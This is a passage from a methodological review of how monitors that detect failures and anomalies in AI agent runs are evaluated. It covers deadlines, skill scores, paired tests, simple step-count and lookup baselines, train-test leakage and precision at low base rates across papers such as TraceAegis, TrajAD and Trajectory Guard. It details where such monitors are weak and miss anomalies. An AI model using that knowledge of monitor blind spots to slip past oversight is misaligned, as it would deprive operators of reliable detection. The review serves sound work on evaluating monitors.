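A deadline fixes this by counting late alerts as misses. *TimeSeriesBench* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2024) credits a detector only if it raises an alert within k steps of the start of an anomalous stretch. With a deadline of three steps, the random monitor from the point-adjustment example catches 14% of stretches instead of 99.4%, and its adjusted F1 falls from 0.68 to 0.14.

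The deadline for an alert should depend on how fast damage happens. In the refund stream, an alert after the contact list has left the company is too late to stop the leak, even if only a few steps have passed. Measuring delay also requires a reliable label for when the anomaly starts. Si and colleagues treat their deadline results as supplementary because some datasets lack this label. Agent failures by omission are particularly hard to label, since the point where an agent should have acted is often a matter of convention.

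### Skill scores

Since every metric has a different chance level and every dataset a different best baseline, forecasters have long reported skill relative to a reference:

skill = (monitor − baseline) / (perfect − baseline)

A skill of 0 means no improvement on the baseline, and 1 means a perfect AUROC. In the main SILENT-Bench data, activations have an AUROC of 0.787 and step count has 0.716. The improvement of 0.071 is a quarter of the 0.284 between step count and a perfect AUROC, so the skill is 0.25. With chance as the baseline, it would be 0.57.

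The skill score becomes unstable when the baseline is nearly perfect. On the 110 failed retail runs, a baseline that always names the last step as the faulty one is right 106 times, and the activation method is right 13 times. The skill score is (13 − 106) / (110 − 106), or about −23, with a confidence interval from −97 to −11.

Skill also exaggerates small improvements. A method that got 107 of those runs right, one more than the baseline, would have a skill of 0.25. On the 47 failed runs of the Qwen airline agent, the best method got 15 right and the baseline got 7, but its skill was only 0.20.

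Naagarajan and Streif also compute a version whose denominator is never below 0.10, which changes −23.3 to −8.5, but the result is still hard to interpret. A plain difference, such as positional lift, is easier to read in such cases, and should always be reported with the number of runs used to calculate it.

### Making the comparison fair

#### Choosing the baseline

The best of several baselines on the test runs will have been partly lucky, which makes the monitor look worse than it is.

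When Naagarajan and Streif chose their position rule on one half of the runs and scored it on the other, its accuracy fell by 0.011 on average and 0.046 at most. The largest change was on the Qwen airline runs, where the lift rose from 0.17 to 0.22. Luck can also inflate the score of a monitor chosen as the best of ten versions, so that choice needs separate data too.

#### Paired tests

A monitor and its baseline should score the same runs, because some runs are hard for both. For right-or-wrong answers, McNemar's test uses only the runs where exactly one of the two is right. If they are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that is right.

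On 58 hand-built failure logs from the Who&When benchmark, a text-based method found the faulty step in 10 and the last-step rule found it in 7. They disagreed on only three logs, and the text method was right on all three. This is weak evidence that the text method is better. If the two were equally accurate, the text method would be right on all three with probability 1/8, and one method or the other would be with probability 1/4. It would take six disagreements, all favoring the same method, to bring the second probability below 5%.

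DeLong's test similarly estimates how much the difference between two AUROCs on the same runs would vary. By this test, activations had a higher AUROC than transcript length (p < 0.001). When several runs come from one task, the comparison has to treat the task as the unit, for the reasons given earlier about correlated steps.

#### Many comparisons

Thirty tests at the 5% level will produce 1.5 false discoveries on average if no method has any skill. Holm's correction limits the chance of making even one false discovery. With three tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2, and the last below 0.05. Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure is more lenient and limits the expected share of false discoveries among the results declared significant.

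Naagarajan and Streif used Holm's correction for their three planned detection tests and the lenient procedure for 30 comparisons of methods that name the faulty step. Six of the 30 comparisons were significant after correction, and all six involved language models finding errors in written maths solutions. None of the comparisons on agent logs were significant.

#### Equal tuning and equal inputs

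A tuned monitor will often beat an untuned baseline, but that result is weak evidence of how good either method is. *PaAno* (2026) publishes the search ranges for 38 methods on TSB-AD, including 15 combinations of settings for local outlier factor, a simple distance method, and nine for KAN-AD, a neural network. *LLM-Generated Feature Pools for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) scores its 350 evaluation series only once, after fixing every design choice.

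The rule for scoring a run can change the outcome of a comparison. Naagarajan and Streif decided in advance to score each run by its most unusual step. On school maths problems with the Mistral agent, this gave activations an AUROC of 0.631 and the text embedding 0.669. Scoring by the last step would have raised activations to 0.669, a tie. They kept the original rule because switching after seeing the result would have meant tuning on the test data.

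The length of the time window matters in the same way. One detector in Anjum's tests had an AUROC of 0.916 with 30-second windows, but only 0.509 with 10-second windows and 0.553 with 60-second windows. A paper that reported only the best window would have made the detector look strong, and a baseline tested with only one window would have been at an unfair disadvantage.

The monitor and the baseline should also get the same information. If the monitor reads arguments and timestamps but the baseline reads only tool names, the comparison tests the value of the extra fields as much as the value of the model. The simplest check is to give a simple method the extra fields too. If the monitor uses failure labels for tuning, the baseline should also have them.

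### Choosing a metric for each use

When a monitor ranks runs for review, the best metric is precision among the top-ranked runs, counting as many as the reviewers can read. If that number is not fixed, average precision can serve as a summary. Even a monitor with low precision can save reviewers a lot of work. Among 1,000 runs with 50 failures, the combined SILENT-Bench monitor at a 5% false-positive rate would select about 76 runs, including 29 failures. A random selection of 76 would contain about four failures. Comparing the monitor with the 76 longest runs is fairer, since sorting by length takes no extra work. If the test set repeats the same few runs many times, the evaluation should report precision per distinct run alongside ordinary precision.

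For live alerts, the main metric should be the share of incidents caught before a deadline, at a fixed number of false alerts per day. A daily count shows the workload, which a per-step rate can obscure when runs are long. At 10,000 normal steps a day, a false-positive rate of 1% per step means 100 false alerts. The baseline is a time-out, a lookup table or a persistence rule that is allowed the same number of false alerts per day. Comparing runs at the same time step shows whether the monitor detects anything beyond elapsed time.

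The metric for naming the faulty step is the monitor's accuracy minus that of the best position rule, chosen on held-out runs. Requiring an exact match can be too strict. On TRAIL, a set of 143 agent logs in which people marked the errors, a GPT-4o judge came within two steps of the labelled error in 18% of logs but never named it exactly. In 81% of those logs, the annotators had marked more than one error. An evaluator can reasonably accept a near miss or any of the marked errors, as long as the position rule is scored the same way.

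## Which baselines published agent monitors report

Of six monitor evaluations from 2025 and 2026, only two compared the monitor with a rule simple enough to write in a line or two. None reported the monitor's precision at the low failure rates an operator would expect. Five cover language-model agents, and one covers road traffic.

In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) describe each run of a multi-agent assistant with 16 features, such as token counts, delays and numbers of steps. They use these features to train standard classifiers, including XGBoost, which needs labelled anomalies, and SVDD, which draws a boundary around normal runs.

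The failure classifier of Cho and colleagues, introduced earlier, adds error rates and message lengths to their table of which activity follows which.

Trajectory Guard, by Advani, is a recurrent neural network that processes an agent's plan step by step. It is trained to reconstruct normal plans and to match each plan with its task, so a plan looks anomalous if it matches its task poorly or the network can't reconstruct it well.

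*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) extracts short sequences of tool calls from normal runs and uses a language model to summarise the conditions under which each sequence occurs. It flags a new run that contains an unfamiliar sequence or fails a language model's check of those conditions.

TrajAD, by a different group (Liu, Zhang and colleagues), is a 4-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on runs with inserted errors. It reads a run and outputs a verdict and the first wrong step.

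Jaiswal (2026), in *Zero-Label Driving Scenario Complexity Detection via Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture*, trained a joint-embedding predictor on 1,322 five-second traffic scenes. The predictor uses the first half of a scene to predict a vector for the second half, and the anomaly score is the distance between the predicted and actual vectors.

The bracketed numbers in the table are the scores a monitor with no skill would get on the same data by flagging everything or ranking at random. A dash means persistence does not suit the method.

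| Monitor | Anomalies in the test | Headline result | Length or count rule | Neighbour or lookup | Persistence | Duplicate check | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathak and colleagues | real runs, 62% and 64% anomalous | accuracy 0.98 and 0.95 (0.62 and 0.64) | no | no | – | no | unit not stated |
| Cho and colleagues | mostly real runs, 25% to 87% failed where stated | AUROC 0.70 to 0.94 (0.50) | yes | lookup of pairs | – | counts distinct paths | by run, and by model |
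| Advani | steps inserted by GPT-5, 46% | F1 0.92 (0.63) | no | no | no | no | by run |
| TraceAegis | staged attacks and faults, 50% | F1 0.97 and 0.94 (0.67) | no | only inside the system | – | no | not described |
| TrajAD | inserted errors, 50% | macro-F1 0.82 (0.33) | none in main text | none in main text | – | none in main text | by sample, and one held-out domain |
| Jaiswal | real scenes tagged as complex, 44% | average precision 0.512 (0.436) | constant velocity | no | no | no | ranking includes training scenes |

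### Where researchers did test simple rules

Cho and colleagues tested more simple methods than any of the other five papers. On nine datasets, they trained a logistic regression on only two numbers, the length of the run and the entropy of its activities (how evenly the agent spread its steps across them). The last column below shows the results for their full monitor.

| Dataset | Length and entropy, AUROC | Full monitor, AUROC |
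|---|---|---|
| ATBench (safety) | 0.555 | 0.894 |
| τ²-bench airline | 0.625 | 0.864 |
| τ²-bench telecom | 0.725 | 0.941 |
| WebArena (websites) | 0.718 | 0.903 |
| τ²-bench retail | 0.596 | 0.779 |
| AgentNet (desktop) | 0.724 | 0.890 |
| SWE-agent (coding) | 0.690 | 0.799 |
| SWE-smith (coding) | 0.695 | 0.703 |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 0.770 | 0.774 |

The full monitor is clearly ahead on seven datasets and adds almost nothing on the other two. These gaps don't measure the value of the activity table alone, because the full monitor also has a stronger classifier (boosted decision trees) and takes message lengths and errors as input.

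Cho and colleagues ran a closer comparison on the SWE-agent data, using logistic regression for both the simple baselines and the per-activity features. Six statistics of the activity sequence, including its length and how often it cycles, reached an AUROC of 0.782. Adding the frequencies of activities and activity pairs raised this to 0.793. The per-activity features reached 0.813, a lead of about 0.02 over the stronger baseline, compared with 0.11 in the table. They still had an advantage because they used message content, which the sequence features did not.

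Length wasn't the main signal on those runs. Alone it scored 0.659, and adding it to the structural features left their AUROC at 0.790.

In the same study, failed SWE-agent runs loop back to earlier activities about twice as often as successful ones, and a loop count has an AUROC of 0.665 as a predictor of failure. On WebArena, successful runs loop more, and the same count scores 0.289. Reversing the rule there would give 0.711, but the designer needs some labelled runs to know which direction to use.

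One of their unsupervised monitors also adds up five kinds of deviation, including unusual length and excess cycling. On SWE-smith, the sum has an AUROC of 0.653, which is worse than the 0.679 for excess cycling alone. On SWE-agent, the sum has an AUROC of 0.747, better than any of the parts they list, and all ten of its top-ranked runs had failed. But about 84% of runs in that test fail, so ten random picks would all be failures about 18% of the time.

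Cho and colleagues report lift (precision divided by the base rate) for their early-warning rules. Lift was 1.27 on airline tasks, 1.02 on SWE-agent, 1.00 on SWE-smith and 0.95 on retail tasks. Random alerts would have a lift of 1, so the rules had useful precision on only one of the four datasets.

Naagarajan and Streif used SILENT-Bench to test two earlier kinds of detector designed for agent runs. A cycle detector had an AUROC of 0.670 and a rare-path detector had 0.619. Both scored below the 0.716 for counting steps, although the intervals overlap.

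#### An untrained network on traffic scenes

Jaiswal deserves credit for testing the same network with random weights, which few papers do. It turns out to explain most of the result.

| Method | Precision in the top 5% | Top 10% | Top 20% | Top 30% | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 56.1% | 57.6% | 55.3% | 52.8% | 0.512 |
| Untrained network | 65.2% | 55.3% | 50.0% | 47.7% | 0.489 |
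| Constant velocity | 50.0% | 40.9% | 39.8% | 41.7% | 0.438 |
| Chance | 43.6% | 43.6% | 43.6% | 43.6% | 0.436 |

The trained network beats chance by 0.076 in average precision and the untrained one by 0.053, so training accounts for 0.023. Jaiswal gives no confidence intervals. Of the 66 scenes in each network's top 5%, 43 were complex for the untrained network and 37 for the trained one. Jaiswal attributes this gap to sampling variation, which is plausible, but sampling variation could also explain the 0.023 difference. Jaiswal also writes that only the trained network stays above chance throughout the ranking, but the untrained one is also above chance at all four cut-offs.

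Earlier in the argument, Jaiswal concludes that trained weights are necessary because the untrained network ranks scene types differently from the trained one, with a rank correlation of 0.024. This doesn't follow, because the correlation compares the two networks with each other rather than with the labels, and the untrained network could disagree with the trained one and still be right about as often.

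The constant-velocity rule assumes that every road user keeps its current speed and direction. It did no better than chance, so the trained network isn't merely detecting acceleration. Jaiswal doesn't report a persistence baseline, which would score a scene by the distance between the vectors for its first and second halves, without a predictor. A count of road users is also missing, and would be worth trying because the highest-scoring scenes that Jaiswal shows are crowded and the lowest-scoring ones are sparse.

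*GURU* (2026) includes a test of four scoring rules on one joint-embedding encoder, using reactor operating data with injected faults. Two of the rules were prediction error and "embedding drift", which is probably a form of persistence. Distance to the nearest stored examples gave the best balance between catching faults and leaving normal operation unflagged. The paper calls this a sanity check, and the data do not come from agents, but the result suggests that an encoder can be useful even when prediction error is not the best score.

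### Beating a baseline that has no skill

Advani compares Trajectory Guard with two classical detectors, Isolation Forest and a one-class support vector machine, both applied to the average of a plan's step embeddings. Their F1 scores are 0.53 and 0.55, and Trajectory Guard's is 0.92. Flagging every plan would give an F1 score of 0.63, higher than either classical detector, because the test set contains 836 anomalous plans and 1,000 normal ones.

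The two baselines have precisions of 0.43 and 0.45, no better than the 0.46 expected from selecting plans at random. Advani chose Trajectory Guard's threshold to maximise F1 on a balanced validation set. The two baselines can't have had the same tuning, because it would have made them flag nearly every plan and score an F1 above 0.6. A third baseline, a variational autoencoder, did better than chance, with an F1 of 0.69 and a precision of 0.86.

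Language-model judges were much stronger baselines in the same test, with Gemini Flash 1.5 scoring 0.95 and GPT-4o mini 0.92. Advani's conclusion that Trajectory Guard is competitive with judges, with much less delay, is therefore better supported than the comparison with classical methods.

Advani also reports recall on two outside datasets, with 0.86 on RAS-Eval, a security benchmark, and 0.92 on the Who&When failure logs. Neither test set includes a normal run, so a monitor that flagged every run would score 1.00. The logs also come in formats that the network never trained on, and it may be flagging them because the formats are new. Scoring successful runs in the same formats would show whether it is.

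The judges in the TraceAegis study were weaker. On the procurement agent, flagging every run would give an F1 of 0.67. Alone, three of the five judges scored below that, at 0.51, 0.54 and 0.65, and the other two scored about 0.84. When used with TraceAegis, the weakest judge rose to 0.74 and the other four to between 0.91 and 0.94.

An ablation can't replace a baseline. When Liu, Ruan and colleagues removed the step in TraceAegis that divides runs into short sequences, F1 with GPT-OSS-120B fell from 0.948 to 0.499. The same model without TraceAegis scored 0.865. Removing the step broke TraceAegis, so we can learn little from that comparison about whether a simpler method would be enough.

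The other ablation keeps the stored sequences but removes the conditions, and it reaches an F1 of 0.89 to 0.91. This version probably still used a language model to read the content, rather than only looking up sequences in a table. It caught about 276 of the 300 anomalies, although half of them were supposed to follow familiar sequences, and its scores differed between language models.

Comparing a model's accuracy with human agreement can also be misleading. Pathak and colleagues write that their two best models exceed the agreement between annotators, which was 97.6% on one dataset and 80.6% on the other. Those figures are Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, so they are not comparable with accuracy. If both annotators flagged about the same share of runs, they agreed on about 98.9% of runs in the first dataset and 91% in the second. XGBoost's accuracy of 98.0%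 on the first dataset would then be slightly below the annotators' agreement.

### Labels that a simple rule could reproduce

Pathak and colleagues collected runs from a stock-market assistant and a research-writing assistant. They labeled a run anomalous if it repeated any agent or tool, if any step returned an error, or if its path departed from the one an expert set for that prompt. A simple script could check the first two conditions without fitting anything, and it would never raise a false alert on these data because those conditions define the label.

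Of the 2,921 anomalous stock-market runs, 1,484 contain a repeat and 1,245 contain an error, but the paper does not report how many contain both. The two-line script's recall is therefore between 51% and 93%, and its accuracy is between 70% and 96%, compared with 98% for XGBoost. On the research-writing data, the script's accuracy could be between 72% and 100%, compared with 95% for XGBoost, so the learned monitor may be much more accurate than the script or no better.

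The paper's analysis suggests that the classifiers rely on the same information. Total steps, unique steps and the numbers of tools and agents are the most influential features in both XGBoost and SVDD. A run with more total than unique steps has usually repeated something. XGBoost missed 13 of the 438 anomalies in the stock-market test, and SVDD missed the same 13 and three more. The researchers describe the hard cases as short runs that drifted off the expected path without repeats or errors, which the script would also miss.

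In Trajectory Guard's data, length alone may reveal which plans are anomalous, because GPT-5 inserted between one and three steps into each anomalous plan. In the two examples that Advani prints, the plan grows from four steps to six and from two to four. If the lengths of normal plans have a standard deviation of 2 steps, length alone would reach an AUROC of about 0.75. If the standard deviation is 4 steps, it would reach about 0.64. Either score would be lower than Trajectory Guard's but higher than those of the classical baselines in the paper.

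TrajAD's data have a similar pattern. Liu, Zhang and colleagues made the runs with wasted steps by inserting loops and detours. In the paper's showcase example, an agent repeats a cleaning action, and TrajAD detected the repetition but the untrained model did not. A count of repeated actions would presumably have detected it too.

TraceAegis was tested on two kinds of anomaly, with 150 of each per agent. One kind is a sequence of calls that does not occur in normal runs, which a lookup table would detect. On the procurement agent, TraceAegis caught all 150 with each of its five language models, so the detections probably came from the stored sequences. The other kind follows a familiar sequence with the wrong content, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry. A lookup table of tool names would miss all of these. GPT-OSS-120B caught 13 of them on its own and 130 with the learned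 conditions.

A perfect lookup table would therefore have caught half the anomalies with no false alerts, for an F1 of 0.67. Flagging every run gives the same F1, but with a false alert on every normal run. A rule that flags both short and long runs might also have done better than chance, because normal runs of the clinic agent average 4.67 calls, while unfamiliar sequences average 3.41 and familiar ones with wrong content average 6.63. The paper doesn't report the spread of lengths, so we can't calculate how much better.

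Liu, Ruan and colleagues also tried TraceAegis on an agent at a technology company, where it caught 132 of 140 staged anomalies in the order of calls. They report this as 94.3% accuracy, but it is recall, and they give no false-positive rate. In one attack, the agent ran the last two stages of a five-stage workflow in reverse order. A table of consecutive pairs of calls would flag this if that order never occurs in normal runs.

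### Prompts, pairs and paths on both sides of the split

The stock-market dataset comes from 525 prompts, each run with every combination of three system prompts and three language models. The resulting 4,725 runs match the class counts, so the paper's total of 4,275 seems to be a misprint. The paper reports a split of 70% for training and 15% each for validation and testing, but not whether all nine runs of a prompt stayed together. If they did not, almost every test run has a run of the same prompt in the training data. The features include prompt length, which can help identify the prompt, and the expert's expected path is specific to each prompt.

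TrajAD's dataset consists of 31,742 pairs, each made of a normal run and a damaged copy of it. The main text describes reserving 10% of each task's samples for testing and does not mention keeping pairs together. If the split ignored pairs, 90% of test runs have the other run in their pair in the training set. A rule that found the training run with the same opening and returned the opposite label would then be right about 95% of the time, without checking either run for anomalies.

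TrajAD evidently made little use of this, since its macro-F1 is 0.82. Liu, Zhang and colleagues also trained a version without any of the household-robot tasks and tested it on those, which is a better reason to trust TrajAD because no twins can leak across that split. That version's macro-F1 was 0.831, compared with 0.709 for the model before fine-tuning and 0.838 for a version trained on those tasks. This is the strongest evidence of generalisation in any of the six evaluations. Naming the wrong step transferred less well, with 38% correct compared with 53%.

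Cho and colleagues split their data by run and also tested across agents. On the three τ²-bench suites, they trained the monitor on one language model's runs and tested it on another's, and the average AUROC fell from 0.877 to 0.786. All the models attempted the same tasks, so this test covers new agents but not new tasks. New tasks can also lower the score, as they did for Zavrak's detector of attacks in tool-call traffic.

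Cho and colleagues are also the only ones who counted repeated paths, and they found that repetition varies widely between datasets. In the coding datasets, 82% of runs follow a unique path. WebArena has 8,337 runs but only 827 distinct paths, and fewer than 4% of its runs follow a unique one. A random split therefore puts copies of most WebArena test paths in the training data. The paper does not include a natural baseline, which would score each test run by the failure rate of training runs that followed the same path.

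The paper counts only five distinct paths in 1,824 runs of τ²-bench telecom, but elsewhere it reports that an automaton for the same dataset needs 63,897 states. Five paths of about 63 steps each would need at most a few hundred states, so the two figures must describe different encodings of the runs.

### The same results when anomalies are rare

Where the papers report the share of anomalous items in these tests, it is between a quarter and seven-eighths. Several papers publish enough figures to calculate the false-positive rate and, from that, the precision at a lower base rate.

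| Monitor and data | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision in the test | Precision at 5% | Precision at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, stock market | 97% | 0.4% (1 of 271) | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| SVDD, stock market | 96% | 3.3% (9 of 271) | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| XGBoost, research writing | 99% | 12% (6 of 49) | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3, clinic | 96% | 3.3% (10 of 300) | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
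| Trajectory Guard, inserted steps | 91% | about 5% of 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.16 |

All five have a precision above 0.9 in the published test. If only one run in a hundred were anomalous, their precision would range from 0.73 down to 0.08. The two XGBoost rows differ by only three points in accuracy, but at that rate most alerts from one would be real, while the other would produce about twelve false alerts for each real one.

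Even the best row is uncertain because it depends on a single false alert in 271 normal runs. The true false-alert rate could be as high as 2%, which would make precision about a third at a 1% base rate. The calculation also assumes that rare anomalies in real use would resemble those in the test, which favors monitors tested on inserted errors.

### Why the simple rules are missing

The papers rarely explain why they left out a step-count or lookup-table baseline, so readers have to infer the reasons from the papers' aims.

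A company without one of these monitors would often use a judge model, which is presumably why TraceAegis and TrajAD use language models as baselines. That comparison is right for a company that already pays for a judge, but beating a judge doesn't show that the task needs a model, because judges can be very poor at it. Phi-3-Mini had a macro-F1 of 0.31 on TrajAD's data, where flagging everything gives 0.33. Naagarajan and Streif cite concurrent work, also by Advani, in which no combination of five judges and five prompting strategies exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 on τ²-bench. Cho and colleagues reached 0.725 on the telecom part of that benchmark using only run length and entropy. The two studies used different runs, and the length classifier was trained on labels, but a judge is not obviously harder to beat than a simple baseline.

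TrajAD has to name the wrong step, which a rule based on step position can do but a count for the whole run cannot. Liu, Zhang and colleagues noticed in early tests that models could score about 71.5% on localisation, often by guessing the right step number without identifying the error. They changed the metric so that an answer counts only if the model also describes the error in words that roughly match the reference. The untrained models fell below 10% on the new metric, and TrajAD scored 53.75%. The new metric penalises guessing, but it also rewards a model for having learned the phrasing of the reference answers. Reporting plain accuracy next to that of the best position rule would have shown how much guessing contributed to the score. A whole-run count could still serve as a baseline for the paper's other main result, which is a verdict on the whole run.

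Trajectory Guard was designed to be fast. It takes 32 milliseconds per plan on a graphics processor and 161 on an ordinary processor, compared with 557 to 735 for the judges. Isolation Forest took less than a millisecond in the same test, and checking a run against the activity table of Cho and colleagues takes at most 0.015 milliseconds. If the goal is a fast monitor, the comparison should include the fastest candidates, including simple rules.

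Published results do not rule out simple methods, though some authors seem to think they do. Advani concludes that standard anomaly detection is inadequate for agent plans because the classical detectors failed. Those detectors all worked on averaged embeddings, which dilute a single odd step, so their failure doesn't show whether counting steps or looking up pairs would work. Pathak and colleagues argue for sophisticated models because normal and anomalous runs overlap in a two-dimensional plot of their features. In their results, XGBoost is right on 98.0% of the stock-market runs, but logistic regression, a linear model, is already right on 94.6%.

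The authors may also think a separate count baseline is unnecessary because the monitor already uses the count as a feature. In that case, reporting the result for that feature alone would take almost no extra work, and it's the only way for readers to learn what the other features add.

### A minimum set of baselines and checks

A short list would have resolved most of the doubts above.

1. The score of flagging everything, or of a random ranking, next to every metric.
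2. The number of steps, the number of repeated calls, and whether any call returned an error, each as a separate rule with its direction fixed on validation data. If the monitor names a step, the best position rule takes their place.
3. A lookup table of consecutive events and the distance to the nearest trusted runs, both using the same fields as the monitor.
4. For a monitor that predicts numbers or vectors, the error of copying the last one. If it scores steps within a run, the null test of OOD-RL-Bench on normal runs belongs here too.
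5. A test on tasks that do not occur in the training data, with the share of normal and of anomalous test rows that do.
6. The counts behind recall and the false-positive rate, precision at base rates of 5% and 1%, and intervals from resampling whole tasks.

Authors can produce the first item and most of the last using only arithmetic on results they already have. For the second, Naagarajan and Streif have released a script that computes a method's gain over the best position rule from the labelled steps and the method's answers, with an interval and a significance test.

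The third also takes little compute. Cho and colleagues built their activity table for SWE-agent, from runs that average 87 steps, in 110 milliseconds. At that speed, checking all 63,484 of TrajAD's runs against such a table would take about a second. A nearest-neighbour comparison of Trajectory Guard's 5,822 test plans with its 5,752 training plans requires 33 million distances between vectors of 384 numbers, which a laptop can compute in seconds. The embeddings already exist because the monitor takes them as input. Running a single judge over the same test set one plan at a time would take about an hour at the delays Advani measured, and the paper reports four judges.

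Adding the test on new tasks after training can take a lot of compute, because the monitor has to be trained again. Splitting the data by task from the start avoids this extra training. Small monitors are easy to retrain. TrajAD would need another fine-tuning run on its one A100 graphics processor, and it already did something similar for the household-robot tasks.

Collecting normal runs may take more resources than any other part of testing a monitor. Showing with 95% confidence that a monitor's false-positive rate is below 1% takes about 300 independent normal runs with no false alerts, and more if there are any. Pathak and colleagues had 49 normal runs in their second test. Liu, Ruan and colleagues collected 1,300 for each agent, but their published scores imply that only 300 were in the test. If a monitor needs few normal runs for training, as a lookup table often does, a larger share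 can be kept for testing without making the monitor worse.
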